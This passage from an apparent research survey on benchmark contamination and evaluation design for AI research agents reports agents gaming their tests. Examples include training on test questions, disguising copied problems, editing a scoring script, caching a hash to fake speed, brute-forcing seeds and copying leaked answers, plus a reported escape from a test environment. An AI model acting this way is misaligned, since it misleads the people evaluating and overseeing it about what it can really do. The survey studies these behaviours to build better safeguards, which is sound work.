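*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asks agents to work out the rules of simulated worlds that do not follow standard physics. It criticises earlier interactive benchmarks for typically keeping the familiar laws and changing only the constants, which is close to what GSM-Symbolic does. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none found the complete altered form.

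The most useful comparison is SciGame, because it pairs each original law with an altered one and keeps everything else the same. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, used 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. They altered each one, for instance by changing an exponent or adding an interaction between two inputs. The agent sees some observations and has to submit a formula. With four observations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula this often:

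| Source of the law | Original | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical science | 66.7% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 20.8% | 9.7% |

None of the nine models recovered any of the altered classical laws under these conditions. In the second row, altering the laws also halved GPT-6 Astra's success rate, even though it could not have memorised those laws if its stated cutoff is right. Some of the drop must therefore come from the altered laws being harder to find, not only from models reciting textbooks. Success fell much further for classical laws, which suggests that familiarity matters too. However, the two groups were altered in different ways, so subtracting one drop from the other would not give a reliable estimate of familiarity's effect.

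Four observations are also so few that a physicist who has never seen the law may find many formulas that fit. One who recognises the law can use the observations to confirm it. Using prior knowledge like this is good science unless the data contradict that knowledge.

Two other parts of SciGame help to separate these explanations. In one, the agent gets both formulas and decides from the data which is correct. GPT-6 Astra chose the altered classical law and submitted it correctly 88.3% of the time, so it could accept a strange law when given one, and its difficulty was in coming up with the law. In the other, the agent answers without any observations. GPT-6 Astra's predictions scored 0.639 out of 1 for the original classical laws and 0.319 for the new ones, which shows roughly how well it can do from prior knowledge alone.

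### Changes that carry information

An ML benchmark could borrow this design, for example by banning a standard component. The language-model template could require a constant learning rate, so that the agent has to stabilise training without the trick it remembers. One of METR's RE-Bench tasks goes further by requiring a language model built without division or exponentials, which rules out the usual design.

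A ban makes the task harder, so the score alone is difficult to interpret. It helps to give a second group of agents a description of a solution that works under the ban. If they succeed and the first group fails, the engineering was manageable and the first group lacked the idea. An agent may also still rely on memory under a ban, because the literature describes many substitutes for standard components.

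Another option is to alter the data so that the usual method fails. Suppose a third of the training documents have their words in random order, and the task description doesn't mention it. The usual method trains on every document, so it wastes much of its five minutes on the scrambled ones. An agent that looks at the data will notice these documents and remove them. Removing them takes only a few lines of code, so the extra difficulty is mostly in noticing them. Telling a second group of agents about the scrambled documents would show whether the first group failed because it didn't notice them.

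Artificial data can also bring back the answer formula. If a benchmark maker generates images with two possible labels from known rules, then gives a random 10% of them the wrong label, no method can have an expected accuracy above 90% on new data made the same way. The maker knows this limit without running an experiment, but the limit doesn't show how close a good researcher could get in a day.

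The most promising change may be to give the agent the same task on two data sets, where one well-known method works better on the first and another works better on the second. Goldie and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms often changed between data sets within a task, so such pairs should exist. The agent would have access to both methods and choose one for each data set. An agent that always picks the method it remembers as best would never get both choices right, while random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. An agent whose experiments lead it to the better method 90% of the time on each data set would get both right in 81% of pairs.

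This keeps the difficulty nearly equal, because both methods are available in both tasks. It also takes fairly little compute. Running two methods five times on each of two data sets takes 20 runs per pair, so 20 pairs would take 400 GPU-hours if each run takes one GPU-hour. The gap between the methods has to be clearly larger than the variation between runs, and the data sets should be new or altered, since an agent may remember which method won on a famous one. The test would cover only part of research, because choosing well between two known methods is much easier than inventing a new one.

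## Can tasks that nobody has solved take the place of hidden answers?

A benchmark of unsolved problems can be entirely public, because there is no solution to leak. But without an answer key, its maker needs another way to check whether a solution is right.

### Problems with a checker but no answer

Epoch AI launched its first collection of unsolved problems in January 2026, with 14 that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need from a few weeks to several years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving each one.

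Solutions to the problems are hard to find but easy to check. Each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that accepts or rejects proposed solutions. One problem that Epoch AI added later is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-row square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody had found such a grid, but a computer can check one almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

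OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, but that matters less than its access to FrontierMath's solutions, because a verifier contains no solution to learn from.

Epoch AI retires a problem once someone has solved it, so it gives models no percentage scores on this collection. The problems can show that AI has reached a certain level, but not which of two models is better. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable as posed. A model may therefore fail because the task is impossible, and a verifier can't detect this because it can confirm that a grid works but can't show that no such grid exists.

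Verifiers can also be faulty. According to the change log for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which grew to 50 problems in July 2026, Epoch AI removed two older problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

It can also be unclear who solved a problem. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a report from a team of three people and Claude. The same week, it credited humans with solving another problem, although a member of that team thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI has since added a "human + AI" label.

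### Erdős problems with computer-checked proofs

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, requires proofs instead. Paul Erdős was a 20th-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August because he considered them especially difficult and interesting.

Each problem is a statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, so a problem can be solved even if its conjecture is false. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

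Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all its attempts, the model solved five problems:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
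| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, all unsuccessful. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The results don't show which of the four models that scored zero is best. GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems, but its lead over those models is probably not luck, because it solved both (74 and 126) in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300.

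The 3% may understate the model's mathematical ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, but there it only had to submit a final answer. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page proof could cite. A model with a correct argument could easily spend its $300 before it finished the Lean version.

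Solving an open problem also may not require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Open problems therefore prevent direct contamination but still allow some derivative contamination, because a published paper may already contain most of the solution. Most of the problems Bloom chose had received a lot of attention from mathematicians, which makes this less likely.

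### After someone publishes a solution

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned the solutions in training. For later models, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

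Dropping those 17 would leave 51 problems and make the comparison unfair to older models. GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 3% to 0%, because both problems it solved in the benchmark run would be gone. A newer model that solved two of the 51 would look better partly because Epoch AI had removed the problems Astra could solve. The dropped problems would still have some use because, as Epoch AI points out, a newer model that fails on a problem an older one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics.

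The plan also depends on publication dates. OpenAI had its proofs before it released them, and a company could train a model on proofs it had not yet published. Outsiders would still think those problems were unsolved at the model's cutoff. There is no sign that this has happened, but the benchmark only guarantees that no solution had been published by the cutoff.

### Beating the best known result in ML

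Most ML research questions aren't answered by a proof. Nobody knows the lowest loss that a language model can reach after five minutes of training on one GPU, and a proof is unlikely to settle it. But a benchmark can publish the task with the best known result and reward only improvements on that result.

Epoch AI recommended tests of this kind in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). Epoch AI describes four features of traditional reasoning benchmarks: the tasks are text-only, they take experts no more than several hours, they are easy to grade, and human experts outperform AI on them. Models now master such tests quickly, so Epoch AI argues that new benchmarks have to give up at least one of these features. Unsolved maths problems give up the last one but can still be easy to grade. The same is true of optimisation tasks, such as making a program faster, where the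 score can keep rising after it passes the human one. But benchmarks that give up a feature take more time and money to build.

ML research tasks usually give up the short duration too. A common way to score them is to measure how much of the gap between a simple baseline and a strong reference result the agent closes:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose the starting program labels 70% of images correctly and the best published method labels 80%. Three agents might score as follows:

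| What the agent does | Accuracy | Share of gap closed | Credit for improvement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works out a modest improvement itself | 76% | 60% | 0% |
| Reproduces the published method from memory | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Finds a better method | 83% | 130% | 30% |

Reproducing a published method scores at most 100%, because no published method beats the reference. The last column therefore counts only the part of a score above 100%.

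Many benchmarks report the whole share, which lets contamination affect scores again. In the example, the agent that remembered the method scores higher than the one that worked something out. Counting only improvement avoids this but produces many zeros. If ResearchGym had counted only improvement over the best earlier method on its main sub-tasks, the GPT-5 agent that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested would have scored zero in 14 of its 15 runs.

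Another option is to give every agent the known methods. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 140 tasks in 12 areas of ML. Each agent receives the full code of at least three strong methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce, so a model that has memorised them gains little. The agent must propose something new. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 on a scale where the best human methods averaged 42.6, although it could have matched the human score by submitting the code it had been given. It beat the human average in two areas, robotics and optimisation.

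### Seven research competitions

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) applies the gap formula to seven competitions from ML conferences and workshops between 2022 and 2024. The tasks include predicting rainfall from satellite data, merging language models and making a model forget part of its training data. The baseline is a simple method that comes with the starting code, and the reference is the top human entry.

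An agent normally has up to five hours to improve its method on development data. The benchmark then takes the version that did best on that data and runs it on hidden test data. The team gave each agent eight tries per task and reported the best result.

The strongest agent, based on Google's gemini-exp-1206, closed 9.3% of the gap on average, mostly because of the rainfall task, where it closed 43.1%. It averaged 3.7% on the other six tasks. A single bad result can also distort the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint best score on four tasks, but its −94.7% on the forgetting task pulled its average down to −5.2%. Without that task, it would have averaged 9.7%.

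These competitions had ended before the agents attempted them, and the best entrants had usually written reports on their methods. The agents could therefore have learned the winning ideas in training, though the code was not always public. Ideas alone don't seem to have helped much, since GPT-4o averaged 5.4% by itself and 3.5% when the team gave it ideas from leading papers and competition entries. The main obstacle was probably turning an idea into working code, so current models might benefit much more from the same information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* database still covered only seven agents in mid-2026, so the 9.3% is best read as a result for the models of early 2025.

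### Optimisation tasks with no known best answer

In some computing tasks, the best human solution is known to leave room for improvement. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses past AtCoder contests in which entrants write programs for problems such as routing and scheduling. *FrontierCS* (2025) began with 156 problems, one of which is to pack shapes made of small squares as densely as possible. According to *Frontier-CS*, it has since grown to 238 problems, including 66 research problems such as speeding up GPU programs. A successor, *FrontierCS 2* (2026), followed in October.

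For each problem, FrontierCS provides an expert's solution for comparison and a program that gives partial credit. The ICML version of *FrontierCS* reports that models remained far behind the experts and that letting them reason for longer did not close the gap.

Partial credit makes scores of zero less common. A model may still earn points with a memorized solution, especially in ALE-Bench, where the contests are already over. But no memorized solution can be the best possible one, so other models can still outscore a model that relies only on memorization.

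Improvements in packing are also much easier to confirm than improvements in most ML research. Once a program has produced a valid packing, anyone can calculate its density, get the same number, and compare it with the record.

### When is an ML gain real?

A Lean proof has to pass the checker only once. FrontierMath Erdős uses a program called Comparator to confirm that a submission proves exactly the right statement with no extra assumptions. Comparator runs outside the model's workspace, so the model can't affect the result by changing files there. The result could then be wrong only if the checking software had a bug or the problem was translated incorrectly into Lean.

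An ML improvement measured in one test may not appear in the next. Training involves random choices that depend on a number called the seed, so the same program can give slightly different results with different seeds. Suppose the reference method from the earlier example averages 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between seeds. If an agent tests 100 changes that make no real difference, once each, and keeps the best, that change will score about 81.25% on average. The agent will seem to have closed 112.5% of the gap, purely by chance.

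Rerunning the winner with new seeds would usually expose this. Telling a real gain from chance may take many runs. If the new method and the reference each get n runs, and s is the standard deviation between seeds, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is

standard error = s · √(2/n)

With three runs each, a real gain of 0.6 points would be hard to distinguish from noise, because the standard error is 0.41 points. Increasing to 12 runs each reduces the standard error to 0.20 points, so the same gain would be about three standard errors. But if each run takes eight GPU-hours, the 24 runs take 192 GPU-hours.

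The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven agents on FML-bench with three seeds and finds that the gaps between the leading agents are small relative to the standard error.

A gain also has to hold up on unseen data. Lyu and colleagues ran two automated search methods that received results from only two of a task's three test settings. As the search continued, scores on the visible settings stayed level or improved while scores on the hidden one fell, which means the search was overfitting to the visible settings.

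Comparisons also need equal resources. When Lyu and colleagues removed their limit on model size, some agents beat the best human methods by submitting larger models. This would be a legitimate way to win an accuracy contest, but it isn't evidence of a better method.

Some gains come from a flaw in the test. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Gemini 3.1 Pro computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster. Using new data for the timed test would have prevented this.

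ML scoring scripts are therefore more like the verifiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems than like Lean. People usually have to write one for each task, and each can have its own loopholes.

### Records that go out of date

In the image example, suppose a paper published a year later reaches 84%. A newer model trained on that paper could reproduce its method and close 140% of the old gap without any new idea. To prevent this, the reference has to be the best result published before the training cutoff of the newest model in the comparison. With the reference at 84%, reproducing the new method scores 100% again.

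ML tasks have an advantage over Erdős problems, which stop being unsolved tasks once someone solves them, because a new record on an ML task can become the next target. Epoch AI expects to keep testing whether models can beat new records in maths, but not to count these as official benchmark problems. Fewer people will have tried to beat a new record than the original one, so it is harder to tell what beating it means.

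*FML-bench* lists a theoretical best score for each task, which doesn't go out of date. If the theoretical best in the image example is 100%, the method that reaches 80% closes 33% of the gap and the one that reaches 84% closes 47%. But this scale no longer shows how a method compares with the best published result, so an evaluator still needs to know that result.

Unpublished records are a bigger problem, because AI companies don't publish everything they know about training language models. If a company trains a model on its internal code, the model may learn a trick that is better than anything in the literature and beat the public record from memory. The risk is greatest for tasks like Karpathy's, which resemble the companies' own work, and is probably much smaller for rainfall prediction.

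### Better results without new ideas

An agent can also beat a record honestly without inventing anything. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 36 tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Sixteen exploited loopholes in the evaluation, and only three used a new approach.

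The researchers checked every solution that Claude had labelled as new, but apparently did not search the rest for new ideas it had missed. The true number could therefore be higher than three, though it would have to be much higher to change the overall conclusion.

A faster program that combines old techniques is just as useful for speeding up AI development as one that uses a new method. But experts still have to read the winning code to support a claim that agents can invent methods, much as mathematicians have to study the Erdős proofs.

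Choosing the right record can make that job easier. Bloom used to object to treating Erdős problems as a benchmark, partly because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. An afternoon of tuning may similarly be enough to beat an obscure ML record. A record that many skilled people have tried to beat, such as the one in the NanoGPT speedrun, is a better target because they have probably found most of the easy gains.

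## What can an agent find during a run that lasts hours or days?

Private, new and altered tasks limit what a model can have learned before a test starts, but they do much less to limit what it can find during the test. A maths model that can only reason and run Python has nowhere to look up an answer, while an ML research agent usually has a whole computer, often with web access, and hours in which to search. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that being able to write and run code also gives an agent many more ways to reach a solution that the evaluators did not intend.

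Even new tasks can be contaminated. Angulo and colleagues point out that an agent could find a benchmark's answers online on the day its makers generate it. Unsolved problems are safer until someone publishes a solution.

### Answers left in the environment

Coding benchmarks often give an agent a copy of a software project from before someone fixed a bug. If the copy includes the project's later history, it also includes the fix. Solutions can also appear in configuration files or in files left over from building the test. Blocking internet access doesn't stop an agent from finding any of these.

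*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 run records from 15 agent benchmarks. Its system, HackDetect, uses an AI judge to check whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using its contents does not count as using a shortcut. In one software task, the agent could read both the corrected code and the hidden tests.

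An audit found that 24 of 36 runs on the AutoLab benchmark benefited from a shortcut. One task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a publicly documented network of 60 comparisons, with no sign of having searched for one itself, and got full marks. It may have remembered the network, so the audit's totals cover more than contamination acquired during a run.

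The result was much better for MLS-Bench, the benchmark that gives agents the best known methods. None of the 139 runs on its shorter version benefited from a shortcut, perhaps because the agents already had the most useful information.

Shao and colleagues built test cases on MLS-Bench showing that artificial data can reveal the answer. In one, the agent has to work out from data which variables influence which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 with hardly any causal reasoning. In another, the random seed was visible. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced its first observation, then made the best choice in every round.

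These leaks are easy to fix once someone notices them. The benchmark maker can shuffle the variables, choose the seed secretly, delete the project history and keep the test labels on another machine.

### Answers on the web

In 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI measured how often search agents find the test they are taking. For *Search-Time Data Contamination*, they ran three of Perplexity's agents on public question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields. They then checked whether the pages each agent had retrieved included copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models.

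The agents found such a copy for about 3.4% of the exam's questions. In one record, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy and submitted the copy's answer instead.

Accuracy was higher on these questions, but they might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. A 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions adds only about half a point to the total score, which matters mainly when the leading models are almost tied. The real effect may be larger, because the check missed copies on other sites.

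In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also checked the content of the pages. They used six sets of medical questions and mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose complete records they could read. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

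Only pages that contained the answer helped consistently. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent came across explicit answers 769 times. It had the right answer 19% of the time before finding one and 79% of the time on the next turn. The first figure is low partly because the agent often had no answer yet. Such leaks affected about 24% of MedMCQA questions but less than 3% of those in MedQA, which come from the US medical licensing exam.

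Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate is probably too high, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of those questions, which could add at most 2 percentage points unless the detector missed some cases. The estimate seems to come from comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its score of 20.8% on questions where it found no benchmark page, but those questions may just have been harder.

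Leaks can also be common but make almost no difference to scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Leaks probably matter more when the model could not have solved the task without them. Shao and colleagues examined 494 successful runs on FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of open-ended scientific reasoning. In 67% of them, the agent benefited from a shortcut, usually by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the others.

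Shao and colleagues treat the 0.447 difference as score inflation. Some of it could have other causes, since the runs that found the paper may have had easier questions. Rerunning the same questions with the papers blocked, as Han and colleagues did with Hugging Face, would give a more reliable estimate of the inflation.

### Agents that train on the test

When an agent's job is to train a model, it can also put the test answers into the training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a small language model's score on a public benchmark. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 tasks. The agents had unrestricted web access. They were allowed to look at the test questions and run the scoring script, but not to train on the test data or start from a different model.

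An AI judge read the code from each run. If it found a violation, the run received the score of the untrained model. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* puts the agents' score at about 28%.

The judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, spread over five agents. Twelve came from Opus 4.6, which had 84 runs. The methods varied a great deal:

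- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and repeated them ten times in the training data. A comment in its code said that the purpose was to overfit.
- Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and, in one case, changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.
- Opus 4.6 also looked up which test questions the model had got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures.
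- In another run, Opus 4.6 used a public training set that happened to contain problems derived from the test.

An honest researcher could easily make the last mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often made a similar one on BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly. The online copy of BFCL stores the test questions under the label "train", and the agent trained on them, which made its score meaningless whether or not it meant to cheat.

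Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. Their other results don't fit this pattern well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags, while MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 were flagged but scored only about 10%.

Agents can also lose track of a rule during a long run. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. After several hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the model's context, the text it can process at one time. A ban on test data could drop out of an agent's context in the same way.

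A private final test would prevent most of this. The agent could practise on public questions while the evaluator kept the final ones on another machine.

### Should the agent have web access?

Cutting off an agent's web access removes much more than leaked answers. With search, Perplexity's strongest agent roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking Hugging Face eliminated only a small part of that gain. Searching the literature is also a normal part of ML research.

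But if a task comes from a published paper, a good literature search will find that paper, so an agent that is better at searching is more likely to contaminate its own result. Tasks whose answers are not online, as in the tests based on unpublished papers, avoid this problem, but they are scarce. Most benchmarks therefore need a compromise between allowing literature search and preventing contamination.

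*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading ML conference, and asked them to write code from scratch that reproduced the experiments. Because agents were given the papers, the leak to worry about is the authors' code. Agents could browse the web, but a blocklist ruled out that code and any known replication. The human experts who attempted some of the papers had to follow the same rule.

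After each run, a program searched the logs for the forbidden addresses, and people reviewed the matches. The team found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero. This is a low rate, but the search would have missed a copy of the code at an unlisted address. Han and colleagues found that such copies are a problem on Hugging Face, where users had reposted restricted tests and sometimes removed the marker text meant to keep them out of training data.

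Another compromise is to let agents search only pages from before a certain date. Han and colleagues tried this with a cutoff one day before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell, but stayed well above those without search. The filter relied on the dates recorded for each page, so it may have let through newer pages with no date. Losing useful pages that contained no leaks may also explain some of the drop.

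The right cutoff date for an agent's search depends on the source of the task. A question written in 2026 from a 2024 paper needs a cutoff before the paper, not just before the benchmark. ResearchGym does this properly because its search stops before any of its five papers appeared.

An offline collection of papers, such as the one in FrontierMath Erdős, gives the evaluator more control, but it has to leave out the sources of the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. They found no leaks on 100 MedQA questions, but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

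FrontierMath Erdős can use papers up to 2022 because its problems were still open in 2026. An ML collection that stopped in 2022 would miss most of what researchers now know about training language models. A useful collection would have to be much more recent, which would make it harder to exclude every task's source. It would also need software, data sets and models for the agent to download.

Evaluators can also give the agent web access and review the run records afterwards. NIST used AI reviewers for this because it had too many records for people to read. Each reviewer got a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples.

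AI reviewers make mistakes, though. On 53 FrontierScience runs that people had also labelled, HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 that copied from a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones. If only 5% of runs involved copying, false alarms at that rate would outnumber correct flags by about four to one. Twelve runs are too few to estimate the rate well, and HackDetect raised no false alarms on the 139 MLS-Bench runs. People should still check the flagged runs, as they did for PaperBench.

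| Compromise | What the agent can use | What can still leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | Almost the whole web | Copies at unlisted addresses |
| Dated search | The web up to a chosen date | Older sources and pages with missing or wrong dates |
| Offline collection | Selected papers and files | Sources of the tasks that remain in the collection |
| Review of run records | The whole web | Anything the reviewers miss |

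These methods work better together. Benchmark designers could combine a dated search with a blocklist, then review the records for leaks that got past both.

### Finding the answer or gaming the grader

NIST separates two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring. Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether the action changed the information the system had about the answer, or how the grader scored an answer that was already fixed.

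PostTrainBench provides examples of agents both obtaining answers and gaming the grader. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the GPQA questions for training, and in an early trial a Codex agent edited the scoring software to raise its result. A tamper-proof grader would not have stopped MiniMax M2.5, and blocking the web would not have stopped the Codex agent, so evaluators need to count the two behaviours separately.

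Some violations involve neither obtaining answers nor tampering with the grader. For example, after repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model that the rules did not allow. Its score would not have measured its ability to train a model.

### Why each run needs its own check

Benchmark makers need to check only once for each model whether their tasks were public before the model's training cutoff. Contamination acquired during a run can differ between runs of the same model, because it depends on what the agent could reach and what it opened.

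Agents can have very different leakage rates on the same questions. On one set of 100 MedQA questions, the rate was 60% for Gemini Deep Research, 9% for Step Deep Research and zero for Valyu. Han and colleagues also found that search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face. No single contamination rate for the benchmark would therefore describe all these agents. The same agent might also get a different result a week later if someone has since posted the answers.

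Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who publishes a score should report the controls on acquired contamination: whether the agent had network access, whether anyone removed answers from the environment, whether anyone reviewed the records, and whether anything outside the agent's machine monitored its connections. Telling the model not to look for answers does not count as a control.

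In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. An agent that escapes may also be able to alter the record of what it did, so outside monitoring matters.

Few reports come close to this standard. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 documents about evaluations in which the model could have obtained outside information. Eight mentioned the subject, and only one properly described any of these controls. Outsiders often cannot supply the missing details themselves, because commercial research agents usually provide only a final summary and a list of web addresses.

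Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form on which evaluators may answer "unknown" if they give a reason. That answer is sensible for training data, which outsiders can't inspect. It is harder to justify for acquired contamination, because evaluators usually have the records of their own runs.

The form also has fields for the harness version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. These details matter because an agent with more time or more attempts has more chances to find an answer.

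For an ML research benchmark, the report should also explain how flagged runs affect the score. PaperBench gives them zero, and PostTrainBench gives them the untrained model's score. Either rule lowers an agent's average, which then reflects both its ability and its rule-breaking. Reporting the score with and without the flagged runs would separate the two. A report on 60 runs might contain these entries:

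| Item | Made-up example |
| --- | --- |
| Web access | Pages dated before 1 October 2025, with 40 blocked addresses |
| Test environment | Project history deleted; test labels on another machine |
| Review of records | AI reviewer read all 60; people checked the 12 it flagged |
| Answers obtained | Confirmed in 3 runs |
| Grader gaming | None found |
| Outside monitoring | All connections logged; none unexpected |
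| Average score | 43% without the 3 runs; 41% counting them as zero |

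## How can one tell whether memory has raised an ML research score?

Run records show what an agent looked up, but not what its model remembered from training. To find out whether memory has raised a score, researchers have to compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, or on the same task before and after disguising it.

### MLE-bench's tests for memory

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried both comparisons when they built *MLE-bench*. They gave agents up to 24 hours for each of the 75 Kaggle competitions and checked whether the agents' scores would have earned a medal against the human entrants. GPT-4o, the model they tested for contamination, earned a medal in just under 9% of attempts.

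They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model (the version before its training as an assistant) was with each competition. They gave it the competition's main page and the five most popular discussion posts, in which winners usually explain their methods, and averaged the probability p that it assigned to each of the N actual tokens:

familiarity = (1/N) · Σ p

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so researchers can use those probabilities to estimate how familiar a model is with a competition. If memory helped, GPT-4o should have done better on more familiar competitions, but Chan and colleagues found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

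This is weak evidence, because a post full of standard code is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. The sample is also small. With 75 competitions, a true correlation must be about 0.32 to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, so familiarity could explain nearly a tenth of the variation in scores and still go undetected. CoDeC, a newer measure of familiarity, may work better. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that six models' median CoDeC scores were 5 to 15 points lower on benchmarks released after their training cutoffs, as expected of a measure of memory.

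For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name and every reference to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% range for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. Recognising the competitions therefore probably added no more than 2.4 points, but that would still be more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals.

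The disguise also hides very little, because an agent that remembers which methods work on photos of diseased leaves can use them without knowing which contest the photos come from. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reused strategies are hard to detect and that their findings may not hold for later models. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic data set after seeing the first few.

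### Later checks on Kaggle tasks

Some later studies have looked for copied code or ideas. *MLE-STAR* (2025) paired an agent's final solutions with 25 discussion posts from seven of the competitions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the solution sufficiently novel in all 75 pairs. This is good evidence against copying only if Gemini can recognise a borrowed idea in unfamiliar code.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared code from an agent called Malena with 1,350 real solutions to 30 MLE-bench tasks. It flagged a pair only if the overlap and the longest matching stretch were both above the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs met both conditions.

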